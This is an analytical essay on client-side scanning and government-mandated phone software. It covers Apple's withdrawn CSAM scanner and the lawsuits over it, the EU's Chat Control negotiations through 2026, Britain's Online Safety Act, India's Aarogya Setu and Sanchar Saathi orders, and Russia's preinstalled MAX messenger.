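From these premises, Abelson and colleagues conclude that no design substantially helps the police without putting law-abiding people at undue risk. As evidence, they cite Apple, which employed some of the best people in the field and still did not produce a trustworthy system. One company's failure cannot prove that every design must fail. Their case is strongest against a scanner that runs on all phones, uses a secret list and reports to an authority.

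### Levy and Robinson's reply

Levy and Robinson (2022), two technical directors in British intelligence writing in a personal capacity, gave the most detailed reply from officials. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, they argued that the debate had focused too much on offenders who share known images. They distinguished seven kinds of online abuse, including grooming, viral sharing by people without a sexual interest in children, and the live streaming of abuse for payment. A safeguard that fails against one kind might work well against another.

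Levy and Robinson also gave figures for the results of reports from scanning and other sources. In 2021 NCMEC received 29.4 million reports worldwide and passed 102,842 to Britain's National Crime Agency. The agency sent 20,038 of those to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. That year, more than 6,500 people in Britain were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily over offenses related to child abuse, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not say how many of these outcomes resulted from the reports. Abelson and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence before any extension of scanning to phones, and the British figures provide only part of it.

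Levy and Robinson respond to concerns about false matches by saying that a match must go through several independent checks before anyone tells the police. Apple's design had such checks, and this is a good answer to the fear of automatic accusations, but it is weaker against the privacy objection because a reviewer must look at someone's private pictures to discover that a match was false.

Levy and Robinson consider scope creep "relatively simple to fix", because child-protection organizations around the world could maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic proof that it contained only CSAM. The organizations would vouch for the list publicly, and auditors would check it in private. Such a system could expose a secret addition by one company or curator, but it could not stop a parliament from openly ordering a second list, or a government from coercing the people who vouch for the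 first. Levy and Robinson expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the technical ones, but believe they are solvable. Abelson and colleagues have the stronger argument on scope creep, because they are concerned with what a government could do once the scanner exists.

Levy and Robinson's best reply is to the objection that people could disable or modify a scanner. They concede that offenders who exchange images might do so, but point out that a child whom an offender is trying to groom has no reason to. They propose a language model that runs on the child's phone, recognizes when a conversation is becoming dangerous, warns the child and suggests reporting it to a human moderator. The child decides whether the moderator sees the messages.

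That proposal complicates the contrast that Abelson and colleagues draw between client-side scanning and antivirus software. A grooming warning is closer to antivirus because it alerts the person in danger, and nothing leaves the phone unless that person agrees. Apple's photo scanner, by contrast, kept the result from the phone's owner and was designed to report that owner. Levy and Robinson therefore make a good case for some on-device safety software, but their best example does little to defend the kind of scanner Apple proposed.

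Abelson and colleagues may also overstate how much evasion matters. A scanner can catch careless people even if skilled offenders avoid it, and the millions of reports from services with well-known scanners suggest that there are many of them. Levy and Robinson caution, however, that many of those reports seem to come from viral sharing. A large number of matches does not show that a scanner is finding the most dangerous offenders.

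### Withdrawal and the lawsuits over it

Apple postponed the scanner in early September 2021, about a month after announcing it. Abelson and colleagues praised the company for publishing its design before launch and for delaying the launch after researchers demonstrated attacks on NeuralHash. The early publication and the delay let critics examine the system before anyone had to rely on it, a chance that users of Green Dam and Smart Sheriff never had.

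Apple canceled the plan in December 2022. It published a detailed explanation in August 2023, according to an update to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. Apple has said in court filings that it abandoned NeuralHash to avoid creating risks to users' security and privacy, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026). In 2021 the company had presented the same scanner as more private than searching photos in the cloud.

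Apple also introduced end-to-end encryption for iCloud data. Apple cannot scan photos on its servers if they are encrypted this way, so dropping the on-device scanner left it without either method for those photos. Critics said the company was failing children whose abuse images were circulating through its service.

Two women who say that images of their childhood abuse spread through iCloud sued Apple in 2024 under the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica. They argued that Apple knew about the problem and chose not to use available tools, citing the scanner it had abandoned. They sought to represent about 2,680 victims, claimed $32.8 billion in damages and asked the court to order changes to iCloud. Judge Noël Wise dismissed their first complaint but let them revise it.

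In July 2026 Wise dismissed the revised complaint and barred the plaintiffs from filing the same claims again. She relied on Section 230, a 1996 American law that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported her finding that no existing law requires companies to search for CSAM. American providers must report such material only if they find it. Wise called on Apple and lawmakers to act and wrote that the victims "deserve better", according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they were considering an appeal.

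The ruling left Apple free to drop its scanner, which it had proposed voluntarily. A mandate would remove that freedom, so Apple could not withdraw a scanner even after researchers found serious flaws in it. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the decision made pending legislation more urgent.

West Virginia took another legal route in February 2026, when its attorney general sued Apple under consumer protection law (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*). The state alleges that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield CSAM from detection, and says it is the first government body to bring such a case over Apple's storage service. In July a federal court sent the lawsuit back to West Virginia's courts (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). The federal court did not decide whether Apple had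 broken the law.

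## European and British plans to scan private messages, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022, while Apple's scanner was on hold, the European Commission proposed a law that could have made similar scanners compulsory. Its official name is the regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse, and its opponents call it Chat Control. The law needs the approval of the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, and after more than four years they still have not agreed on it.

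### Detection orders

Under the proposal, a hosting or messaging service would first assess the risk that people used it for child abuse and take steps to reduce that risk. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would require the service to search its users' content for up to two years, or up to one year for grooming. The service would report what it found to a new agency, the EU Centre, whose staff would discard plainly unfounded reports and pass the rest to the police.

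An order could target three things: known images, which analysts have already confirmed as CSAM; new images, which are not yet in any collection; and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them. Hash matching works only for known images, and software can find grooming only by analyzing conversations.

The Commission's proposal covered end-to-end encrypted services. It let each service choose its method, but an encrypted service ordered to scan messages would have had to give up its encryption or use client-side scanning. A day after the proposal came out, a group of organizations, companies and security experts warned in ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) that governments could use it to force encrypted services to scan.

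### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It kept compulsory orders but wanted only courts to issue them, for a limited time and as a last resort. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*, the orders were to target users already known for offenses involving child sexual abuse material. Parliament also rejected scanning encrypted messages.

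The governments needed two more years. Belgium, Hungary and Denmark each drafted compromises while they held the Council's rotating presidency, according to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text* (2025). Belgium's version would have barred users from sending pictures, videos or links unless they consented to scanning. Denmark's first text, in July 2025, would have required high-risk services to detect known and new child abuse material. A revision later that month limited the search to images and web addresses, dropping the text and audio included in earlier drafts, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. By mid-October the compulsory version still lacked enough support, as Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light* reported.

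Denmark then proposed making scanning voluntary, and the governments agreed on November 26, 2025, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2025). The Council deleted the chapter on detection and added that nothing in the regulation obliges a service to detect anything. It also told the Commission to assess within three years whether compulsory detection was necessary and feasible, so a future Commission could propose it again.

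Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and the Netherlands opposed even the voluntary version, according to TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*. Hungary complained in a statement circulated by the Council of the EU (2025) that this version was not significant progress in protecting children. Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible, told Parliament that he was disappointed and preferred Parliament's version.

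Parliament wants to require services to search the accounts of particular suspects only, while the Council would let services choose to search everyone. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports that the governments doubt whether Parliament's orders would be useful in practice, because the police can already request a suspect's data and examine it themselves.

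### The interim rules lapse and return

A separate, temporary law covers the scanning that companies do by choice. In December 2020 the EU's privacy rules for telephone and internet providers began to apply to messaging services, which removed the legal basis for scanning messages. The EU adopted an exemption that took effect in August 2021 and later extended it to April 3, 2026. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the exemption covered scanning by Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app.

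In December 2025 the Commission asked to extend the exemption by two years. Parliament would accept only a much narrower exemption, and two rounds of talks in March 2026 failed. On March 26 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the exemption lapsed eight days later. Meister reported in June that some large companies had kept scanning. The lapse is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if scanning stopped.

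Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told government leaders on June 18 that it was time to find a political agreement. The Council's presidency proposed that governments adopt the rejected extension as their own position and send it back to Parliament for a second reading. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an internal note of June 22, describes this as unprecedented when Parliament had voted a proposal down. At a second reading, unlike at the first, Parliament can reject or amend the Council's text only with a majority of all its members, so absences and abstentions count in the text's favor.

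On June 26, EU governments backed reviving the expired temporary rules on child sexual abuse material (Tar, 2026, *EU countries back reviving expired temporary rules on child sexual abuse material*). The rules returned in July and last until April 3, 2028. In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, Rudl (2026) calls Metsola's handling of the July vote a political maneuver. The revived exemption does not apply to end-to-end encrypted communications, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

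### The negotiations in December 2026

Talks on the permanent law began on December 9, 2025. Negotiators have provisionally settled most of it, including the EU Centre's tasks and the duty of services to report abuse they find. In June, Meister reported a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content, which would probably rule out client-side scanning.

The Council's June note contains more limited wording, which keeps encrypted communications within the law's scope but creates no obligation to decrypt them or to create access to them. A service such as Signal might still have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse, but the law could not make it read messages. The wording does not address a company that chooses to scan on its users' phones, as Apple once planned to do.

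The gap matters because Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of 2026, has proposed changing the permanent rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland wants to drop the rules' express protection of encrypted messages. The French outlet Contexte published the leaked document on December 1. The German Bar Association warned that the change could permit client-side scanning.

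Most of the open dispute concerns unencrypted messages. According to a German diplomatic cable of November 18, at least nine governments want to let services look for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. France and Hungary call grooming a red line. Parliament's negotiators insist that any search of private messages must target specific users, have a judge's approval and look only for known material.

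Earlier in the year the presidency had proposed a compromise that treated public and private content separately. Authorities could order services to search public posts under a light procedure, while orders for private content would have to name specific users. Services could also search private content voluntarily, but they would have to notify the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend the search. The Council's lawyers objected that this still amounted to a general search of private communications, Meister reports. They saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

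Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, argues that a court would strike down any law allowing mass surveillance. The lawyers' opinion gives her argument some weight because they advise the governments that want the scanning. The opinion also helps explain why more political pressure has not moved Parliament's team. Negotiators again failed to agree on private chats at the sixth round in late September, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). The German cable shows that Ireland was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

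The governments' ambassadors met on December 2 to discuss a new mandate. Reuter's report of that day mentions no decision and describes success at the round planned for December 8 as far from certain. One option under discussion combines voluntary scanning of everyone with detection orders broader than Parliament wanted. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous because the choice had been between mass surveillance and targeted measures, and the option included both. If the talks fail, the interim rules still run until April 2028.

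### False alarms and base rates

The number of innocent people a scanner would expose depends partly on the base rate, the share of illegal material in everything it searches. Suppose a service scans one billion messages, of which 1,000, or one in a million, are illegal. A classifier that catches 90% of the illegal messages finds 900. If it also flags 0.1% of the lawful messages, it raises about one million false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is then correct, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all messages correctly.

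In a laboratory test with equal numbers of legal and illegal messages, about 99.9% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Accuracy figures therefore mean little without the proportions of legal and illegal material in the test. *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), by the children's rights organization Terre des Hommes, gives an accuracy of 99.9% for AI tools that detect new material but doesn't include those proportions.

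Supporters of scanning reply that the example does not apply to scanning for known images. Terre des Hommes and the Commission's 2022 impact assessment both give an estimated error rate of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing tool. At that rate, scanning a billion messages would have about a one in 50 chance of producing a false match. The table compares PhotoDNA with the classifier, and with the same classifier used only on suspects, assuming that one in a thousand of the suspects' messages is illegal.

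| What the service searches | Messages | Illegal messages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's messages, with the classifier | 1 billion | 900 of 1,000 | about 1 million | 0.09% |
| Suspects' messages, with the classifier | 1 million | 900 of 1,000 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| Everyone's messages, for known images only | 1 billion | 900 of 1,000 | 0.02 on average | nearly 100% |

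The reply is valid, since people who oppose all scanning because of a million false alarms are relying on a figure for classifiers. But PhotoDNA's false-match rate is an estimate that outsiders have been unable to confirm. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, points out that independent researchers cannot use the real database and have to test on substitutes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found false matches among photographs of faces, which suggests that the true rate depends on which pictures are scanned.

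For grooming, the impact assessment relied on Microsoft's own figure of 88% accuracy for its tool. The Commission took this to mean that reviewers would clear 12 of every 100 flagged conversations. That is far better than the classifier in the example, and a company can achieve it by flagging only the most obvious cases and missing others. Strangers would still read private conversations between people who did nothing wrong. The Commission's later evaluation of voluntary scanning did not establish whether this was proportionate, according to a Digitale Gesellschaft representative cited by anoni.net.

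A correct match can also implicate an innocent person. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked people's social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. Wilde notes that the scanners had worked as intended, but a prosecutor had to read every referral before dropping it. Their unit has 13 prosecutors for this work, and each completed more than a thousand cases in 2025.

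The same unit tested classifiers on material that the police had already seized and found false positive rates of 5% to 7%. The prosecutors had tuned the classifiers to miss as little as possible on suspects' devices. A messaging service would choose a stricter setting and accept more misses, so it would be unfair to apply the 5% rate to a billion messages and predict 50 million false alarms.

Wilde objects mainly that no one can establish an error rate for new images in advance. Testers can check a hash scanner against its list, but they cannot assemble a representative sample of images that nobody has identified. The Commission nevertheless set one reliability standard for all three targets. Wilde would allow detection of known images with published error rates, and would require a registered plan for measuring accuracy before any order to detect new images.

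This argument is convincing about missed images but less so about false alarms. Reviewers can count how many flagged pictures turn out to be innocent, whether or not anyone had seen them before, but they cannot count the abuse the classifier missed. Once a service had started scanning, it could therefore measure the harm to innocent users fairly well, while the benefit to children would remain uncertain.

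### The child-protection case and the scientists' letters

Child-protection organizations focus on the abuse that goes undetected without scanning. Two days before the interim rules lapsed, a coalition warned in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) that services would lose the "legal clarity" that let them detect, report and remove abuse. It called this "not a hypothetical risk" and said children would feel the consequences from the first day. The IWF, the British curator of hash lists, also maintains that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy.

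Their practical argument is that police depend on these reports. According to the European Commission's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse start with images and videos that online services report. The Commission also cites 61.8 million reported files and a more than thirtyfold rise in grooming reports over five years. The file count does not measure how many children suffered abuse, because many people can share the same video. The 80% figure is better evidence that scanning matters, although it covers reports about public posts as well as private messages.

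Terre des Hommes stresses prevention, arguing that warning a child early in a grooming attempt can avert harm that a later arrest would not undo, and that removing images of victims spares them further circulation of those images. The organization expects the EU Centre to filter out false alarms before they reach the police.

The organizations also want permanent rules, since temporary ones come up against a deadline every few years. In December 2025 a coalition of children's rights advocates called for a lasting legal basis that covers every form of abuse, including grooming. *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance urged the Irish presidency in July 2026 to secure a permanent legal basis while balancing it with online privacy.

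Scientists have written five open letters against the plans since 2023. In the first, they repeated the warning that attackers could use doctored pictures to frame someone or swamp the police. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which searches the web for abuse images, replied in its *EU academic letter response* that its own experience was practical, not theoretical. It had used the tools the scientists criticized to get millions of images and videos taken down, and it compared the feared attacks to false alarms sent to fire departments.

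That comparison is fair for deliberate flooding, which public services already have to manage. However, the Canadian group succeeded mostly by removing material from the open web, where a mistaken match takes a picture off a website rather than exposing the sender of a private message.

More than 500 scientists eventually signed the September 2025 letter against Denmark's draft, which would have made scanning compulsory. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, quotes their central claim in *'Danger to Democracy'* that on-device detection, however engineers build it, "inherently undermines" the protection of end-to-end encryption. Denmark switched to voluntary scanning two months after the letter, but scientists objected to that as well, heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reported.

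The fifth letter appeared as the talks neared their deadline. It had 594 signatures on December 1, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026) and more than 650 a day later (Alvy, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, 2026). The scientists now call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", which challenges the supporters' best answer to the base-rate example. They compare routine scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police.

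Some critics also fear that governments will extend the system to other uses, such as finding memes that mock them. They expect scanning to inhibit teenagers, for whom sexting can be a normal part of growing up. They support the European Parliament's view that services should search only the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

Each side tends to overlook a valid point made by the other. The scientists offer no replacement for the reports that now start so many investigations, and searches limited to suspects cannot find first-time offenders whom nobody suspects yet. The child-protection organizations often defend all three kinds of detection by citing the accuracy of only one. The evidence for permitting known-image matching on unencrypted services is considerably better than the evidence for grooming detection, but neither justifies scanning on the phone.

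### Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain passed a scanning power into law while the EU was still debating the issue. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act, which received royal assent on October 26, 2023, lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find and remove child abuse material in public or private messages. The power covers terrorist material only in public content. Ofcom can also order a service to make its best efforts to develop or obtain a tool against child abuse.

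Before issuing an order, Ofcom must get a report from an outside expert and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. A service that disobeys can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament did not exempt encrypted services, so an order to one of them would force the same choice as a European detection order.

The messaging companies responded by threatening to leave. In February 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, said the app would leave Britain rather than undermine its users' privacy. The following month Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said his company would not weaken its encryption even if Britain blocked the service. The threats mattered because millions of British people, including ministers and officials, use WhatsApp every day.

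On September 6, 2023, as the bill neared the end of its passage, the junior minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Whittaker welcomed this as a victory, while the government said its policy had not changed.

The government was right about the law, since the minister's statement did not remove the power from the bill. The statement made any early use of the power against Signal or WhatsApp politically difficult, but it only postponed the dispute over feasibility. Levy and Robinson had argued a year earlier that engineers could solve the problem, and a later minister could accept their view without asking Parliament for a new law. The accreditation test concerns how accurately a tool detects illegal material, so a scanner could pass it and still make phones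 less secure.

Ofcom consulted from December 2024 to March 2025 on the accuracy standards and how it would use the power. When the consultation closed, ministers had not approved any standards, and Ofcom had issued no orders under the section. Ofcom cannot require a particular tool until ministers have approved the standards and the tool has met them. Signal and WhatsApp stayed in Britain after the Act passed, and in 2026 ministers instead pressed Apple and Google to make children's phones block nude images.

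## State apps on every phone in India and Russia, 2019 to 2026

India's government has twice made a state app compulsory by executive order, without the long debates that the EU and Britain held over scanning. It backed down within weeks both times. Russia passed a law on preinstalled software in 2019 and now requires a state-backed messenger on every new phone.

### Aarogya Setu, 2020

India launched Aarogya Setu, a contact-tracing app, in April 2020. It used Bluetooth and location data to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The government described it as voluntary, but on April 29 it told its 4.8 million employees to download the app at once and to come to the office only when it showed them as "safe", according to The News Minute's *Centre mandates Aarogya Setu for all public and private employees*. On May 1 the home ministry extended the requirement to all public and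 private employees and made the head of each organization responsible for ensuring that all staff had the app. Local authorities had to ensure the same for all residents of containment zones, the areas under the tightest lockdown. Deccan Herald's *Centre tones down mandatory clause on Aarogya Setu app* reported that employers who failed to enforce the order risked jail.

The order relied on employers, who could check their workers' phones and keep people out of the workplace. Phone makers had no part in it. Internet Freedom Foundation's *45 organizations and 105 prominent individuals push back* records the joint protest that followed.

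On May 17 the ministry issued new guidelines. Employers now had to ensure only on a "best effort basis" that workers with compatible phones installed the app, while district authorities were to advise residents to use it. The Wire's *In new guidelines home ministry eases up on compulsory use* called this a climbdown. The new wording also fixed a practical problem, since employers could not reach full coverage if some staff had no smartphone. However, the government still recommended the app, and a cautious employer could still insist on it.

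### What Sanchar Saathi does

The next compulsory app was Sanchar Saathi, or "Communication Partner", which the telecom department launched in January 2025 to offer an existing website's services on phones. Someone who loses a phone files a police complaint and submits the phone's IMEI number through the website or the app. Network operators then refuse service to that handset, even with a new SIM card. If anyone inserts a SIM card, the police can trace the phone more easily, as Prime Minister Narendra Modi explained in a radio broadcast covered by IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helped recover over 14 lakh lost phones* (2026). The missing phone doesn't need the app installed, because the operators check the IMEI on their own networks.

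Users can report suspected fraud by call, text or WhatsApp message through the app, including calls from abroad that show an Indian number. Because criminals use forged identity papers to open mobile connections in other people's names, users can also disown any connection in their name that they do not recognize.

The Sanchar Saathi app requests much more access on Android than on an iPhone. According to the Department of Telecommunications' *Sanchar Saathi App Privacy Policy*, the iPhone version uses only the camera, to scan an IMEI barcode, and photos and files, to attach evidence to a report. The Android version also detects the phone's numbers, sends a text message to register the user, and reads the call and message logs so that the user can report an entry. *The Sanchar Saathi App*, by the Indian legal services organization SFLC.in, points out that Android grants this kind of access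 all or nothing. To report one scam text, a user has to give the app access to every stored message.

NDTV's *Does Sanchar Saathi spy on you?* reported a forensic analysis that found no broad snooping in the version then available, although the app recorded some call details after registration. NDTV noted that Instagram and other popular apps ask for similar or greater access. But Instagram is optional, and the analysis could cover only the current version of Sanchar Saathi. Shrey, the founder of ShipSec AI, told NDTV that continuous background syncing and the possibility of future updates made transparency and safeguards essential.

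### Five days from order to withdrawal

On November 28, 2025, India's telecom department gave selected phone makers 90 days to put the Sanchar Saathi app on new phones and to try to add it to phones already made. Industry sources said the department had not consulted them. The deputy telecom minister said the department had set up a working group, which other makers joined but Apple did not, according to Storyboard18's *India reverses mandate for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi app on smartphones* (2025).

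Reuters made the order public on December 1 in *India orders smartphone makers to preload state-owned cyber safety app* (2025), which reported that users could not delete the app. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Reuters that the government was removing consent "as a meaningful choice". The ministry confirmed the order that evening.

On Tuesday, opposition members of Parliament accused the government of planning a snooping tool, and the Congress party demanded a rollback. The telecom minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, replied that the app was voluntary and that users could "easily delete it from their phone at any time". He did not explain how this fitted with the order that the app's functions must not be "disabled or restricted". *Sanchar Saathi App* (2025), a Press Information Bureau factsheet published the same day, called the app "fully voluntary" and also mentioned the directions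 that made preinstallation mandatory.

Scindia later said that people had misconstrued the clause, as Business Today's *Govt decides to remove clause making pre-installation of the app mandatory* (2025) reported. His reading is possible, since the published wording barred manufacturers from crippling the app and did not mention what owners could do with it. But it also gave owners no right to delete the app, and manufacturers could have complied most safely by storing it in the system area, where owners could not remove it.

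Unnamed sources also disclosed Apple's position on Tuesday. According to LexisNexis' *Apple to resist India order to preload state-run Sanchar Saathi app*, the company planned to tell the government that it did not follow such mandates anywhere in the world, because they created privacy and security problems for its operating system. It did not plan to go to court or take a public stand. Samsung was still reviewing the order that day, but by Wednesday sources said it did not intend to comply either. *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app* (Ellis-Petersen, 2025) reports that Google also refused.

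On December 3, Randeep Singh Surjewala, a senior Congress politician, submitted a notice in Parliament calling on the government to state its legal authority for a "non-removable app", and warned that such an app could contain a backdoor. Scindia told the lower house that he was open to amending the order if people raised genuine issues (Sharma, 2025, *Ministry scraps order to pre-install Sanchar app*). Hours later, the ministry dropped the requirement.

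The official reason for dropping the mandate was the app's "increasing acceptance". The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) said that 14 million people had downloaded the app and that 600,000 had registered to do so in the previous day, ten times the usual rate. The mandate had been meant to speed up adoption, so on this account it was no longer necessary.

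The figures do not support that explanation well. India had about 735 million smartphones, so 14 million downloads would cover about 2% of them. Reuters had reported a total of only 5 million two days earlier, and the market research firm Sensor Tower counted just over 3 million monthly users in November. The one-day surge came during a national argument about the app. The same ministry statement said the mandate was for "less aware citizens", the people least likely to have rushed to download it. Political and commercial opposition explains the timing much better.

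On December 4, after the government had announced the withdrawal, two sources at phone makers said they were still waiting for formal notice of it. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, welcomed the reversal but wanted to see a legal order. On December 2, a lawyer had asked the telecom department for information about the directions. According to TaxGuru's *Transparency Dispute Over Government App Pre Installation Directions* (2025), the department refused on December 27 under an exemption that protects people's safety and confidential sources, and pointed to the press release as evidence that preinstallation was not mandatory.

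### Fraud, duplicate IMEIs and the privacy test

Cybercrime was a real problem in India. The government's cybersecurity agency counted 2.04 million incidents in 2024, up 28% from 2023. People also reported 123,672 "digital arrest" scams and related crimes that year. In a digital arrest, a caller poses as a police officer and frightens the victim into paying.

Criminals can rewrite a stolen phone's IMEI number to match another phone's. India's Department of Telecommunications described cases in which the same IMEI was active on several devices in different places at once. Such numbers are hard to act against because blocking one could also cut off an honest owner. India has a large second-hand market, and someone who unknowingly buys a stolen phone can lose their money and become an abettor in the crime. An app on every phone would have shown the IMEI check to buyers who had never heard of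 it.

Opponents invoked the constitutional right to privacy, which nine judges of India's Supreme Court recognized as fundamental in 2017 in a case brought by the retired judge K.S. Puttaswamy. A government measure that intrudes on privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, and be proportionate to it. SFLC.in accepted that fighting fraud and phone theft was a legitimate aim, but argued in a statement of December 2 that the order was unnecessary because the website, helplines and public education could achieve the same aim with less intrusion.

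The government's own results support this objection. By December 2025, the government had blocked 4.2 million lost or stolen phones and returned 723,000 to their owners without a preinstalled app. It credited another tool, which rates phone numbers by their risk of fraud, with preventing losses of 4.75 billion rupees. Banks and payment services use that tool on their side of a transaction, so it does not depend on what is on the customer's phone.

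By late November 2026, about a year after the withdrawal, the app had been downloaded nearly 30 million times and more than 1.4 million phones had been returned. That works out at about 56,000 phones a month, compared with 50,000 in October 2025. Downloads had roughly doubled while monthly recoveries rose only a little, which suggests that recoveries depend mostly on the networks and the police.

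The better justification for the mandate was fraud reporting, which relies on users. But even a few active users can achieve a lot. Modi praised a man in Pune whose reports of more than 300 suspicious numbers contributed to the cancellation of about 18,000 connections. Adding the app to hundreds of millions of phones would not necessarily have produced many more users like him.

The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. The telecom security rules let the government require phone makers to assist "in relation to tampered telecommunication equipment or IMEI number". That wording arguably covers a tool for checking IMEIs, but it less easily covers an app that also handles scam texts and looks up internet providers, on phones that nobody has tampered with.

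SFLC.in did not think that letting users delete the app would solve the problem. It argued that many people do not understand permissions well enough to decide whether to remove a government app, and that journalists and minorities might censor themselves if they knew one was on their phones. A single flaw could also expose millions of devices at once, as Smart Sheriff's flaws had exposed South Korean children on a smaller scale. In an analysis presented by Singh (2026), scholars at Jindal Global Law School argued that the public debate had focused on privacy and missed a more basic violation of free speech. Because of the withdrawal, no court had to rule on these arguments.

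### What India asked of phone makers next

Indian officials kept approaching phone makers after December. In January 2026 the authority that runs Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, asked the IT ministry to talk to Apple, Google and other companies about preinstalling its new app, so that users would not have to download it separately. Aadhaar links a 12-digit number to the fingerprints and iris scans of nearly 1.34 billion people, who use it for banking, telecom services and airport entry.

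This was a request, not an order, and it stayed private until March. LexisNexis' *Government proposal to preload Aadhaar app on phones faced pushback* drew on letters from MAIT, the phone makers' trade association. MAIT argued that companies would need separate production lines for India and for export, and that preinstallation "would not drive greater public good". It also said that only Russia made government apps compulsory on phones. On March 10, MAIT wrote to oppose another request, for a disaster-alert app called Sachet.

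The IT ministry rejected the Aadhaar proposal after consulting the electronics industry. The authority announced the decision on April 17 without giving a reason. Aadhaar was the sixth state app in two years that officials had wanted preinstalled on new phones, and the industry had opposed all six, according to Dawn's *India drops proposal to mandate national ID app on smartphones after pushback* (2026). A senior official told reporters that the ministry did not support preloading any app "unless it is considered very essential", an exception that leaves the government free to try again.

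Other proposals would have gone further than requiring an app. In January, Dawn's *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt* (2026) reported that the government was considering whether to make 83 security standards, drafted in 2023, legally binding. The standards would have let government-designated laboratories examine phones' source code. They would also have required makers to scan phones regularly for malware, keep a year of system logs on each device, and tell a government center about major updates before releasing them. MAIT replied that scanning would drain batteries, that phones lacked room for the logs, and that security fixes could not wait for officials. The IT ministry's top civil servant promised to consider legitimate concerns with an open mind.

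One of the 83 standards would have required makers to let users uninstall preinstalled apps, including the kind that the telecom department had tried to impose six weeks earlier. The two proposals came from different parts of the government and suggest that it had no settled view of who should control a phone's software.

Officials were also considering a rule to keep satellite-assisted location switched on, with no way for users to turn it off. Apple, Google and Samsung objected, according to Dawn's *India weighs greater phone-location surveillance; Apple, Google and Samsung protest*. An industry group called the measure unprecedented.

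### Russia's preinstallation law and MAX

Russia, by contrast, started with a modest requirement and added to it. A law signed in December 2019 required smartphones, computers and smart televisions sold in the country to come with Russian software from a government list. After several delays, it took effect on April 1, 2021. The phone list included a browser, a search engine, maps, social networks, a payment service and the portal for state services. The law was closer to industrial policy than to safety regulation, since its main purpose was to help Russian developers compete with foreign ones.

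The Russian press had nicknamed the preinstallation law the "law against Apple" because Apple does not let outsiders preinstall apps on iPhones. Apple and the government settled on a compromise that displayed Russian apps prominently without Apple having to ship them on the phone. When someone in Russia set up a new iPhone, a screen offered the approved apps, which the user could download from Apple's store or decline.

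MAX is a messenger from VK, a Russian technology company under state control. In August 2025 the Russian government ordered that it be preinstalled on all mobile phones and tablets from September 1. Critics say the state could use it to track people, according to Pakistan Today's *India revokes order to preload cybersecurity app on smartphones after outcry*. Unlike WhatsApp, MAX does not encrypt chats end to end.

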